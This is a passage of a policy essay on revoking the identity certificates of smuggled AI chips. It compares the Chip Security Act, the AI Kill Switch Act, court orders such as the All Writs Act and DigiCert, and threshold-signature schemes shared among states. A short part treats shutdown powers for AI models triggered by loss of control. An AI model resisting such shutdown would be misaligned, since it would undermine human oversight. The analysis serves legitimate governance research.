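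Under the June text, the department would have 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to impose the requirement. It could accept periodic audits of a data centre, periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that has secure control of the chips, or estimates of a chip's location from signal timing. None of the listed methods involves an identity certificate, although the department could approve others. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random. A data-centre operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first.

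Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty for companies to report to BIS whenever these methods fail to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, after a reasonable time to check or repair the method, or when there is evidence of tampering. The department would be free to omit this duty. CAIS Action Fund said that under an earlier text, companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June trigger is easier to meet, so a report under it would be a reason to investigate but would not prove smuggling.

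The power to keep records may be more useful for revocation. The department could keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current user of each, and require companies that design, make, sell or distribute them to supply the information. It could also verify ownership and location itself. If the record included serial numbers, BIS could identify a diverted chip without relying on the vendor's goodwill. It could then send Nvidia a list of certificates to revoke, or check whether Nvidia had chosen the right ones.

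The June text doesn't mention revoking a chip's identity, but it does cover kill switches. It says that "nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a set area.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording does not support that claim. A law that does not direct an official to do something may still leave the official free to do it. To forbid kill switches, Congress could have written that the Secretary may not require them. CAIS Action Fund was writing about an earlier version, but by its own account that version said only that nobody should read the bill as requiring a kill switch.

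Another item in the same clause says the bill does not direct the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act or other laws. The drafting is awkward, but it seems meant to preserve existing powers. If one of those powers already allowed BIS to demand a kill switch or a revocation, the bill would not take that power away.

Supporters could fairly reply that the clause would still matter in a dispute. If the department claimed that the bill itself authorised a kill switch, an opponent could point out that Congress had specifically said the bill does not direct one. The department's best answer would be the provision on later enhancements, which requires it to study ways to prevent unauthorised use of the chips and then allows it to require the enhanced mechanisms it considers appropriate. Whether those could include disabling a chip is open to argument.

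Revocation is a further step removed, though it could hinder a chip's "functionality" if that word covers confidential computing for customers who require attestation. On the safest reading, the June text would give BIS better evidence but no express power to order a revocation. The text would also extend the limits on judicial review in existing export-control law to the new rules.

The bill's wording on kill switches and reporting may still change. The March version quoted by Rehman required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version requires them only to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations. By July, congressional leaders planned to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures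 for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report of 3 December that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the measures. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the defence package but expected to do so within days.

### A shutdown power that Congress might write

A bill from July 2026 is an example of an express power to order a shutdown, though it concerns AI models rather than chips. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require certain companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their systems. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

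Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill under which the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to slow or shut down a system. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and one that failed to maintain the means of shutting down could face up to $2 million a day.

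The bill also limits when the government may act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists loss of control over a model as one trigger, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage as another. Incidents during red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would write detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents qualify. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee.

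A similar law for chips could let BIS order Nvidia to revoke a certificate in cases of diversion, and could set a penalty for refusal. The June text of the Chip Security Act includes none of these provisions, even though the two bills were before Congress in the same summer. That makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to give BIS this power by implication.

The comparison is limited because a model's developer often runs it on computers that it owns or rents, and so can shut the model down directly. A diverted GPU belongs to somebody else, often abroad, and revoking its identity does not stop it from running. In addition, the thresholds in the July bill deal with emergencies, while smuggling is a continuing offence for which a delay of a few days may matter much less. If Congress gave BIS a power over chips, Congress could reasonably require more procedure before an order took effect.

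### Chips that never move

BIS has recently extended its controls to forbidden customers who use chips remotely. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres abroad, which gave them computing power without importing the hardware. An interim BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*.

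Export licensing has traditionally depended on what the item is, where it will go and who will receive it. Under the new rule, it also depends on whom the data centre serves. An operator in Malaysia might therefore need a licence for GPUs that are still where Nvidia shipped them. If it has no licence, or breaks the terms of one, the GPUs count as diverted.

The Chip Security Act would do little to detect this. Its opening assessment covers chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the main requirement in the June text concerns chips that have gone to forbidden destinations. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three measures bound for the defence bill, does target remote access.

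BIS has a stronger claim than the vendor to decide these cases. Nvidia usually can't see who is renting a GPU or who ultimately owns the tenant. BIS could require the operator to keep customer records as a licence condition, and compare them with what other agencies know about those customers. It also has to interpret its own rule, including how much computing power counts as significant.

Revocation might also work better against a cloud company with a forbidden customer than against smugglers. The company probably has lawful customers too, and some of them may insist on attestation. The threat of losing them could persuade it to drop the forbidden one. The presence of lawful customers is also a reason to start with a certificate hold and a warning, because revoking the GPUs' identities would disrupt those customers even though the company could end the violation by cancelling one contract.

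## The case for courts

A federal judge has no stake in chip sales or trade policy. Nvidia sells the chips, while BIS writes the export rules, grants the licences and decides who has broken the rules. If BIS needed a court's approval to revoke the identities of two hundred GPUs in a Malaysian data centre, it would have to put its evidence in a sworn statement and persuade someone outside the agency. The owner could respond to that evidence, the judge would give written reasons, and a higher court could correct a mistake.

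Court orders could also protect the vendor. Apple told the US government in at least 70 cases that it would unlock a phone, but only if a court lawfully ordered it to. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016), a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, describes this practice, in which Apple also supplied technical wording for the order. If Nvidia adopted the same policy for diverted chips, it could tell customers abroad that neither its own staff nor BIS could revoke a chip's identity without a court order.

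No US court appears to have ordered the revocation of an accelerator's identity, so the case for courts relies on general powers and on decisions about telephones, websites and wind farms.

### Taking the chips

The usual court order against smuggled goods is a seizure warrant, which lets officers take property that is probably connected to an offence. Forfeiture makes the government the owner. US law allows both for illegally exported goods, and prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against the goods themselves without first convicting anyone.

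After a forfeiture judgment, the government would legally own the chip, so it could request revocation as the owner rather than as an outsider. It could instead leave the certificate valid and sell the chip to a lawful buyer. Lenders and later buyers can assert claims before the court decides, although protection for innocent owners varies by forfeiture statute.

Officers who can carry the servers away hardly need a revocation. They can't do that in Shenzhen, where only Chinese officials could enforce a US judgment. But US courts can hear forfeiture cases about property abroad, and Nvidia could respond to a judgment by revoking the chip's identity from California. The forfeiture would then matter mainly as a formal finding about who owns the chip, and the revocation would be the only part anyone could enforce.

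### Ordering the vendor to act, or to stop

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. To get one against Nvidia, the government would have to show that Nvidia was breaking a legal duty or about to break one. The government's best argument, though a doubtful one, is that vouching for a listed chip counts as servicing it under General Prohibition Ten.

An injunction against the smuggler would be easier to justify. Under the federal rules, it would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted in concert with the smuggler. Nvidia could argue that truthfully answering a stranger's question about a certificate isn't acting in concert with anyone.

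In the best-documented case of a court intervening in certificate revocation, the court delayed it. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a fault in how it had checked that customers controlled their web domains. Industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. According to heise online's *DigiCert*, one customer, the healthcare-benefits company Alegeus Technologies, sued in Utah for breach of contract and won a delay of up to seven days.

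The court issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. According to *DigiCert*, an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley, 2024), the order came about 20 hours after DigiCert notified customers. Within an hour of the order, DigiCert decided to postpone revocation for other customers too, citing the effect on critical infrastructure. It revoked all 83,267 web certificates by 3 August.

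Slides from an industry meeting, CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), set out the test for a temporary restraining order. The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship is in its favour, and that the order would benefit the public. Alegeus argued that revocation would impede millions of people's access to healthcare accounts, while a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. According to the slides, however, the court did not receive all the contract documents, and industry rules require customers to accept immediate revocation in such cases.

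A cloud company could seek a similar order against Nvidia. Its contract claim would be weaker than Alegeus's, because Nvidia does not promise in its public terms to keep a chip's certificate in good standing. Nvidia could strengthen its position by copying DigiCert's standard agreement. As a commenter on Rowley's report points out, that agreement allows revocation if the customer joins a government list of prohibited persons or operates from a destination prohibited under US law. The cloud company could still make the argument about harm, since tenants who leave may never return.

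### How far a company must help

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. A court can use it to make a third party help carry out another order, such as a search warrant.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court's permission to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone. The company gave the FBI technical information but refused to lease the line that agents needed to install the device unnoticed. The Supreme Court held that the company had to help. It reasoned that criminals were probably making ongoing use of the company's facilities, that helping would take little work and the government would pay for it, and that the FBI had no other way to carry out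 the surveillance.

In 2016 the US government tried to use the same law against Apple. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but could not get past the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, prosecutors asked for Apple's help on 16 February, and a magistrate judge ordered it the same day. Apple would have had to write new software to defeat the passcode protections, sign it with its own key and load it onto the phone.

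Apple objected, arguing among other things that the government could not force it to write and sign code it disagreed with. The FBI then got into the phone without Apple's help. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California withdrew its order after a government status report of 28 March (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). No appeal court decided whether the order was lawful.

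Orenstein had refused a similar request in February, in a case about a drug dealer's iPhone. The telephone company had owned the line the gamblers used, but Apple had sold the phone. The government replied that Apple still owned the phone's software and only licensed it to the user. Orenstein rejected this argument because the dealer had not used the licensed software to commit his crimes in a way comparable to the gamblers' use of the telephone line. He warned that accepting the argument would let the government enlist the maker of almost any device containing licensed software.

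Nvidia's position is between Apple's and the telephone company's. It no longer owns the chips it has sold, and its software licence would probably give a court no better basis for an order than Apple's. But it still runs the status service, and a smuggler who rents GPUs to cautious customers benefits whenever those customers use the service to check a certificate. Only Nvidia can sign a revocation, and signing one takes far less work than writing new software. However, Nvidia could raise Apple's objection to compelled speech, since a revocation is a public statement in its name.

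Prosecutors would also have to identify a court order that the revocation would help carry out. The FBI could not search a locked phone, but officers can seize a server whether or not its certificates are valid. An injunction forbidding a smuggler from renting out the chips would be a better basis than a seizure warrant, because Nvidia could help the smuggler defy the injunction by reporting the chips' certificates as "good".

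Congress's silence could be another obstacle. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act does not let courts grant relief that Congress has considered and declined to adopt. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act without a power to revoke, Nvidia could cite this reasoning. The ruling does not bind other judges, however. The All Writs Act might therefore work against a proven smuggler who rents out GPUs, but it is a poor basis for a general power to revoke.

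Nvidia would at least be entitled to object to a court order before it had to act. Techdirt's *DOJ Using Antiquated 1789 'All Writs Act'* (2014) quotes an earlier ruling that ordered a manufacturer to try to unlock a phone. The judge gave the manufacturer a chance to argue that the task was too burdensome, because courts had held that due process required a hearing on that point. This protects the company that has to do the work, but not the owner of the device.

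### Orders made in the owner's absence

Courts can act quickly by hearing only one side. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to help it disable Waledac, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control (a botnet). Without first notifying the people who had registered the domains, the judge ordered VeriSign, which ran the central register of .com domains, to take 277 domains offline. That cut many of the infected computers off from their controllers.

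VeriSign's role was much like the one Nvidia would have in a revocation. VeriSign had done nothing wrong, but it controlled a central record that the botnet depended on. The judge could act against the botnet through VeriSign without knowing who the criminals were or where they lived.

In a later case, in June 2014, a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than twenty domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides web addresses for home computers and small businesses. Criminals were using some of these addresses to control malware. Microsoft intended to block only those, but a technical error also interrupted service for lawful users, millions of them according to No-IP. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with the company. No-IP said it would have helped if Microsoft had contacted it beforehand.

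An order to revoke a model certificate shared by thousands of chips could do similar damage. A judge who hears only from the government may not realise that the certificate also covers other owners' chips, and those owners would not be at the hearing to explain this.

The federal rules limit restraining orders made without notice to the other side. The applicant must explain why the court should not give notice, and the order ordinarily expires within 14 days unless the court extends it.

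### *Ralls* and the foreign owner

A case about wind farms offers the best guide to what the US government may owe a chip's owner. Ralls Corporation, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four American companies in Oregon to develop wind farms near a naval installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated after the deal closed. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

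In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the President's order had taken Ralls's property without due process. It said the government should have told Ralls about the official action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the President acted. Ralls had met officials and submitted its own evidence, but it could not address the government's concerns because it did not know the case against it.

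The law behind CFIUS bars courts from reviewing the President's decision, but Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, explains why Ralls's case could still go ahead. A general ban on review does not block a constitutional claim unless Congress clearly intended it to, and Ralls was challenging the procedure, not whether the wind farms were a threat. The ruling led the government to give Ralls 3,487 pages of evidence four months later, according to *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

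An American cloud company could rely on *Ralls* if BIS ordered its GPUs' identities revoked, and a foreign-owned company operating in Texas probably could too. Either would still have to show that revocation deprives it of property. Unlike Ralls, which had to sell its companies, the owner of a revoked chip keeps it. The government would say that only Nvidia's statement about the chip had changed. The owner could answer that the statement made the chip rentable, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

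A company in Malaysia might also have no right to due process. *Ralls* drew on earlier cases in which the D.C. Circuit extended due process to foreign groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organisations and that had a presence or property in the United States. A Malaysian company with an American office or bank account might therefore qualify. A lab in Shenzhen with neither would almost certainly fail, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

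*Ralls* does not apply when Nvidia revokes an identity on its own initiative, because the constitutional guarantee restrains the government, not private companies. If BIS only hinted that it wanted a revocation, the owner would first have to prove that the government was responsible for it.

### How little of BIS's work courts can review

People can normally challenge a US agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn it if it is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. But Congress exempted most of BIS's work. A section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, excludes functions under the Export Control Reform Act, with two exceptions. One concerns civil penalties, so Nvidia might get a formal hearing if it refused an order and BIS fined it, but this exception wouldn't help the chip's owner.

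*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) shows what kind of legal challenge remains. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a textile company in Xinjiang on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit said that the company could argue only that the department had acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers). To win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear, specific prohibition in the statute. The court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

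The department's own rules require "specific and articulable facts" before it lists a company. But Katsas held that this kind of review does not cover whether the facts support the decision. A chip owner who complained that BIS had copied down the wrong serial number would therefore have no remedy through such review, though the owner might still be able to bring a constitutional claim like Ralls's. Changji also made a due process claim, but this appeal did not decide it.

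The ruling also makes it easier for BIS to claim a power to order revocation. The Act lets the Secretary of Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless the law prohibits that action. The court relied on this clause to approve listings for human-rights abuses, even though the Act's section on the list does not mention them. BIS could argue that the clause also covers an order to revoke a smuggled chip's identity. Nvidia could reasonably reply that the Secretary's power to act does not include a power to make a company sign something. Under such limited review, however, Nvidia would have to show that BIS had violated a clear prohibition, and the Act does not appear to contain one about certificates.

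Other courts may be no more willing to intervene. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Congress had made the department's functions under the Act effectively unreviewable. Courts can be much more demanding when the Administrative Procedure Act applies. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to suspend its place on a Defense Department list of companies with supposed links to the Chinese military. *Contrary to National Security* contrasts that case with the Entity List, whose targets cannot invoke the same procedural requirements.

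Judges' attitudes may be changing. Donohue (2026) finds courts less willing to defer to the government in areas touching on national security. That could help a company whose case depends on the meaning of the Act, but the exemption remains. Judges could check the evidence behind a BIS revocation order only if Congress provided for it, and the June text of the Chip Security Act does the opposite.

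### Delay, secrets and expertise

Critics of involving a court would point first to delay. The Utah and California orders each took a day or less, but both judges acted before the other side had argued its case. In Brooklyn, where Orenstein insisted on hearing Apple, the government applied in October 2015 and waited almost five months for a ruling. Courts rarely rule quickly when they hear everyone. But the difference in speed between courts and BIS is smaller than it looks, because agencies can be slow too. Moloney (2025) writes that Entity List decisions often involve prolonged delays.

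Secret evidence is a harder problem, because BIS may prefer to let smuggled GPUs run rather than reveal the informant who located them. *Ralls* lets the government withhold classified material, and judges can examine it in private. In *Abdul Waked Fares, et al v. John Smith, et al*, the D.C. Circuit rejected an argument by targets of US sanctions that the government must either disclose its evidence or drop the sanctions. These rules protect sources, but an owner may receive only a vague summary and have to trust the judge to notice a mistake.

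Secrecy can also be excessive. Lawyers for the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC requested the proposal behind the company's Entity List entry, and two years later a federal judge found that BIS had not adequately justified withholding the records (WorldECR, 2025). A records request would therefore be a very slow way to contest a revocation.

Whether a chip was smuggled depends mostly on invoices, customs papers and witnesses, which judges handle every day. Judges know little about certificates, however. Alegeus described DigiCert's deadline as self-imposed when it came from industry rules, and the court had heard from nobody who could correct this. For the technical part of an order, a court could require a list of the device certificate serial numbers and have the vendor check it before the judge signs, much as Apple supplied wording for orders to unlock phones.

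Many owners are beyond a US court's reach, which is the remaining objection to relying on courts. A judge could still order Nvidia, a Californian company, to revoke a certificate, although a foreign court might order it to do the opposite. But the process could be unfair to the owner. A Malaysian company that bought its GPUs in good faith would have to hire American lawyers to contest the order, and might expose its staff to a criminal investigation by appearing in court.

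### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

The law could require a court to authorise each revocation in advance, or allow a court to review it later if the owner complained. Prior authorisation would require the government to assemble its evidence before anyone lost business. The court would often hear only the government's side, because a smuggler who knew about the hearing could sell the chips before customers saw any warning. Even so, a judge could reject a weak case or remove from the order a certificate that covered other people's chips.

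Court review after a revocation lets BIS or Nvidia act immediately and lets the judge hear both sides. But the owner has to bring and pay for the case while losing tenants. Smugglers would rarely sue, and neither would many innocent buyers abroad, so mistakes would go uncorrected when the owner was least able to complain. Prior authorisation protects those buyers better because it does not depend on them going to court.

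Congress could combine the two by letting BIS order a certificate hold at once. The hold would expire after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Nvidia would notify the owner when the hold began, and the owner could respond in writing from abroad. Permanent revocation would wait for the judge's decision.

This procedure should apply only to diversion. If an attacker steals a chip's private key, Nvidia should be free to revoke the certificate at once, without asking a court.

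## The case for an international body or shared keys

Nvidia, BIS and the federal courts are all American. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that buys Nvidia GPUs therefore depends on one foreign country to keep its chips' identities valid, and that country's policy towards Malaysia may change after the sale. If several states had to agree before anyone could revoke an identity, a change of policy in Washington would matter less. Nvidia could also promise buyers abroad that no single government can revoke their chips' identities.

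A treaty on AI would create a greater need for shared control. If the United States and China agreed to limit training of the most powerful models, each would want some way to act against chips the other had hidden, and neither would accept a mechanism the other controlled. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that a trusted third party could in principle inspect both sides and enforce the rules. They think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trusted, so they propose building its role into the chips.

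States could share the power to revoke by giving the decision to an international body, or by dividing the signing key among themselves so that none could use it alone. Neither arrangement appears to exist for accelerators, so the evidence comes from design proposals and from the organisations that manage internet addresses and names.

### Treaty proposals without a finished design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises several treaty proposals that would rely on controlling chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on computation with chip registries and licences that chips can check offline. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty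 whose members would verify one another's compliance. In April 2026 such proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation. The summaries do not name a body that could order a particular chip's identity to be revoked, though the full proposals may be more specific.

The IAEA is a weak precedent for such a body. It inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot disable a reactor remotely. A chip agency with similar powers could investigate a missing server and report what it found, but somebody else would have to order the revocation.

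The paper also rates 20 ways of governing chips by how close they are to use. It finds that people have proposed requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip, but have not designed such a system in detail. A related idea, in which a training run starts only after several parties have signed, gets the lowest rating, "speculative", and nobody has built a prototype. For both ideas, it is unclear who the signatories would be, how they would manage the keys, and what would happen if one of them failed to respond.

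### Chips that need permission to run

Like the 2024 proposal for disabling chips remotely, the most developed proposals use expiring licences, but they could divide control of the licences among several parties. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could require a current licence. Depending on the configuration, that licence might need signatures from any one government in a group, a majority of them, or all of them.

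Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner can block any message telling the chip to stop. Revoking an identity certificate avoids this problem if the chip has customers, because they can look up the revocation themselves and the owner cannot easily prevent it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that would be harder to defeat. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data. Each block would work as follows:

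1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

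Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

The random number does not identify the chip, so an authoriser who wanted to refuse a smuggled GPU would also need proof of which GPU the request came from. An identity certificate could help provide that proof. So even with expiring licences, somebody might still have to decide which identities to reject.

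Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the authorising key, so that a thief who robbed one of them could not issue licences. The paper does not settle who those parties should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. Losing the key would be as serious as having it stolen, because the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

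These designs would also take years to reach most data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for wide deployment. Sharing the power to revoke certificates would require new software and a political agreement, but no new chips.

### Does the key holder always decide?

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. The paper concerns the control of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. People affected by an agent would make contributions for or against letting it run, and the result would become a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. A regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives could hold the key. Any of them could ignore the result, so the paper treats custody of the key as a basic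 question of trust.

Within one country, the authority that orders a revocation doesn't have to hold the key, because the law can compel the key holder to comply. Nvidia holds the key to its certificates, but if Congress passed a suitable law, a court could order the company to sign a revocation and fine it for refusing.

A decision to revoke a chip's identity is much harder to enforce when the key holders are states than when they answer to one country's courts. If China held part of a shared key and refused to use it, other states could protest or retaliate, but no court could reliably make China sign. An international council might vote for revocation but get too few signatures to carry it out. To avoid this, the states that vote should also hold the parts of the key, and the number of votes required should match the number of signatures required.

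Choosing those states would be difficult. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major powers to insist on a veto over new rules for chips, because without one, other states could write rules against them. Smaller states might share one vote as a bloc. A larger group would be harder for any one government to dominate, but it would take longer to agree.

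### How many states can block, and how many can disable

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key into shares, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. At least *k* of the *n* shareholders must take part to make a signature. *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities* (Shrishak and Shulman, 2020) explains that the result can be checked like an ordinary signature. A customer's verifier would not need to know that several states had made the signature.

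Suppose five states hold key shares and four must sign to revoke an identity certificate. The other states can still revoke it if one refuses, but not if two do, so any two states can protect the chip's owner.

If the chip needs a new licence every month, and four of the same five states must sign it, any two can disable the chip by refusing to sign and letting the licence expire. Requiring four signatures therefore leaves the owner more exposed than it does when the states are signing revocations, because four states must agree to revoke.

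In general, *n* − *k* + 1 states can prevent a signature. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. In this example it would be one state, and one refusal leaves the four signers that the rule requires. For five states, the possibilities are:

| Signatures required | States needed to revoke a certificate | States needed to disable a chip by refusing a licence |
|---|---|---|
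| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If five states can sign licences, an owner who wants a chip to stop only when four of them refuse should ask for licences that need two signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest going further and accepting a licence from any one major state, so that a chip is disabled only if all of them refuse.

Such a rule also protects smugglers, because if one signature is enough, a government that wants smuggled chips can license them itself, perhaps in secret. Petrie and colleagues point out that proving a state has not issued a licence is harder than proving it has. Shared revocation has a similar weakness, because two states that can block a mistaken revocation can also block a justified one. No threshold removes this problem, since states can sign or refuse to sign whether or not the accusation is true.

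The designs also differ in what happens when a state does nothing. Under shared revocation, a missed signature leaves a certificate valid, whereas missed licence signatures can stop every chip. Suppose each of the five states independently misses one licence deadline in a hundred. If four signatures are required, the chance that at least two states miss the same deadline is about one in a thousand. With daily licences, that would stop every chip about once every three years. If only two signatures were required, it would almost never happen. In a war or trade dispute, however, several states might stop signing at once. Longer licences would allow more time to fix a failure, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

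States could exploit the power to refuse a signature. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuses to sign the updates that everyone else's chips need. Its rivals' data centres would stop while its own kept running. One remedy is to let a majority extend the existing permission when the full group can't agree. With only three blocs, though, two could still threaten to disable the third's chips. Another remedy is to let chips fall back to a small set of tasks that nobody can forbid, but this would be technically very difficult.

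Some states might want this power over one another. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing, so that countries falling behind could press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. That could help keep a treaty together, but a data-centre owner could lose its business over a dispute unrelated to how it used its chips.

### What would have to change at Nvidia

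Nvidia's existing status service would complicate a shared system, because customers rely on signed "good" answers that soon expire. If four of five states had to sign every "good" answer, any two could block the answers by refusing to sign, and careful customers would start rejecting every chip within about a day. The revocation system would then share this weakness with expiring licences.

To avoid this, Nvidia could keep signing "good" answers on its own, while customers' verifiers ignored a "revoked" answer unless the group had signed it. Nvidia could still harm an owner by not answering. To guard against that, a verifier could rely on the last answer it received, but then it might miss a new revocation.

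Nvidia would also have to share its root key, because otherwise it could certify its own new status service and bypass the group. Nvidia would need a strong reason to give up that control, and so would the US government, which now needs to persuade or compel only one American company.

### A similar design for internet addresses

Shrishak and Shulman have worked out how organisations in different countries could share a revocation key. Five regional registries allocate the internet's numerical addresses and run a certificate system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets networks check who is entitled to direct traffic to a block of addresses. A registry that revokes a certificate can make those addresses unreachable from networks that enforce the check. Each registry must obey the law of the country where it is based, though its members are spread across many others.

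Under the proposal, each registry would hold one share of the keys, including those at the top of the system. A member who wanted a change would send its consent to all five registries, whose computers would help to sign only after confirming that consent. Because the registries often disagree about how to respond to law enforcement, Shrishak and Shulman expect a government to find it hard to coerce enough of them.

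The consent check makes the system fast, but it would not work in diversion cases, because the holder of a smuggled chip will not consent to revocation. Officials in each state would have to examine the evidence. BIS might then have to show an informant's report to several foreign governments, though it may be reluctant to show one even to an American judge.

The registries do not seem to have adopted the idea. *SoK* (2024), a review of the system's security, still lists decentralised revocation as a subject for future research. According to *pqRPKI* (2026), each registry operates its own top-level certificate. Five organisations that already work together have apparently not agreed to share a key in the six years since Shrishak and Shulman published their design, and rival governments would probably find it harder to agree.

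### The Dutch order of 2011

RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, is based in Amsterdam. On 8 November 2011 the Dutch police ordered it to prevent changes to the registration of four blocks of addresses until 22 March 2012. RIPE NCC complied, and told the registered contacts that they could challenge the order in the Dutch courts.

The request had come from the United States. A translation of the order posted to the RIPE mailing list shows a Dutch prosecutor telling the registry to act in accordance with a US court order, in a case handled by federal prosecutors in New York. According to a post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, the prosecutor threatened to seize the registry's administration if it refused, though the post is weaker evidence than the order itself.

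RIPE NCC announced that it would take the prosecutor to court, hoping to establish what such orders could require. On 10 January 2012 it lifted the lock because it had concluded that the order lacked sufficient legal grounding (RIPE NCC, 2012). Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations* reprints a later statement in which the registry said it had taken independent legal advice before lifting the lock. Shrishak and Shulman report that the court dismissed RIPE NCC's case. They also imply that the registrations were locked because of the dismissal, which does not fit the registry's own dates.

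An international agency that held the key to chip identities could face the same pressure. If it had its headquarters in The Hague, a Dutch prosecutor acting on a request from the United States might order it to revoke a certificate. The agency could comply first and object later, as RIPE NCC did, but a cloud company that relied on the certificate might lose its customers in the meantime.

The comparison is limited because RIPE NCC is a private association, while a treaty organisation usually has immunity from its host country's courts. Immunity would not help if Nvidia still held the key, since an American court could order Nvidia directly. Sharing the key would offer better protection. If four signatures were needed, a Dutch order forcing one holder to sign would not be enough.

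### ICANN and the Russian domains

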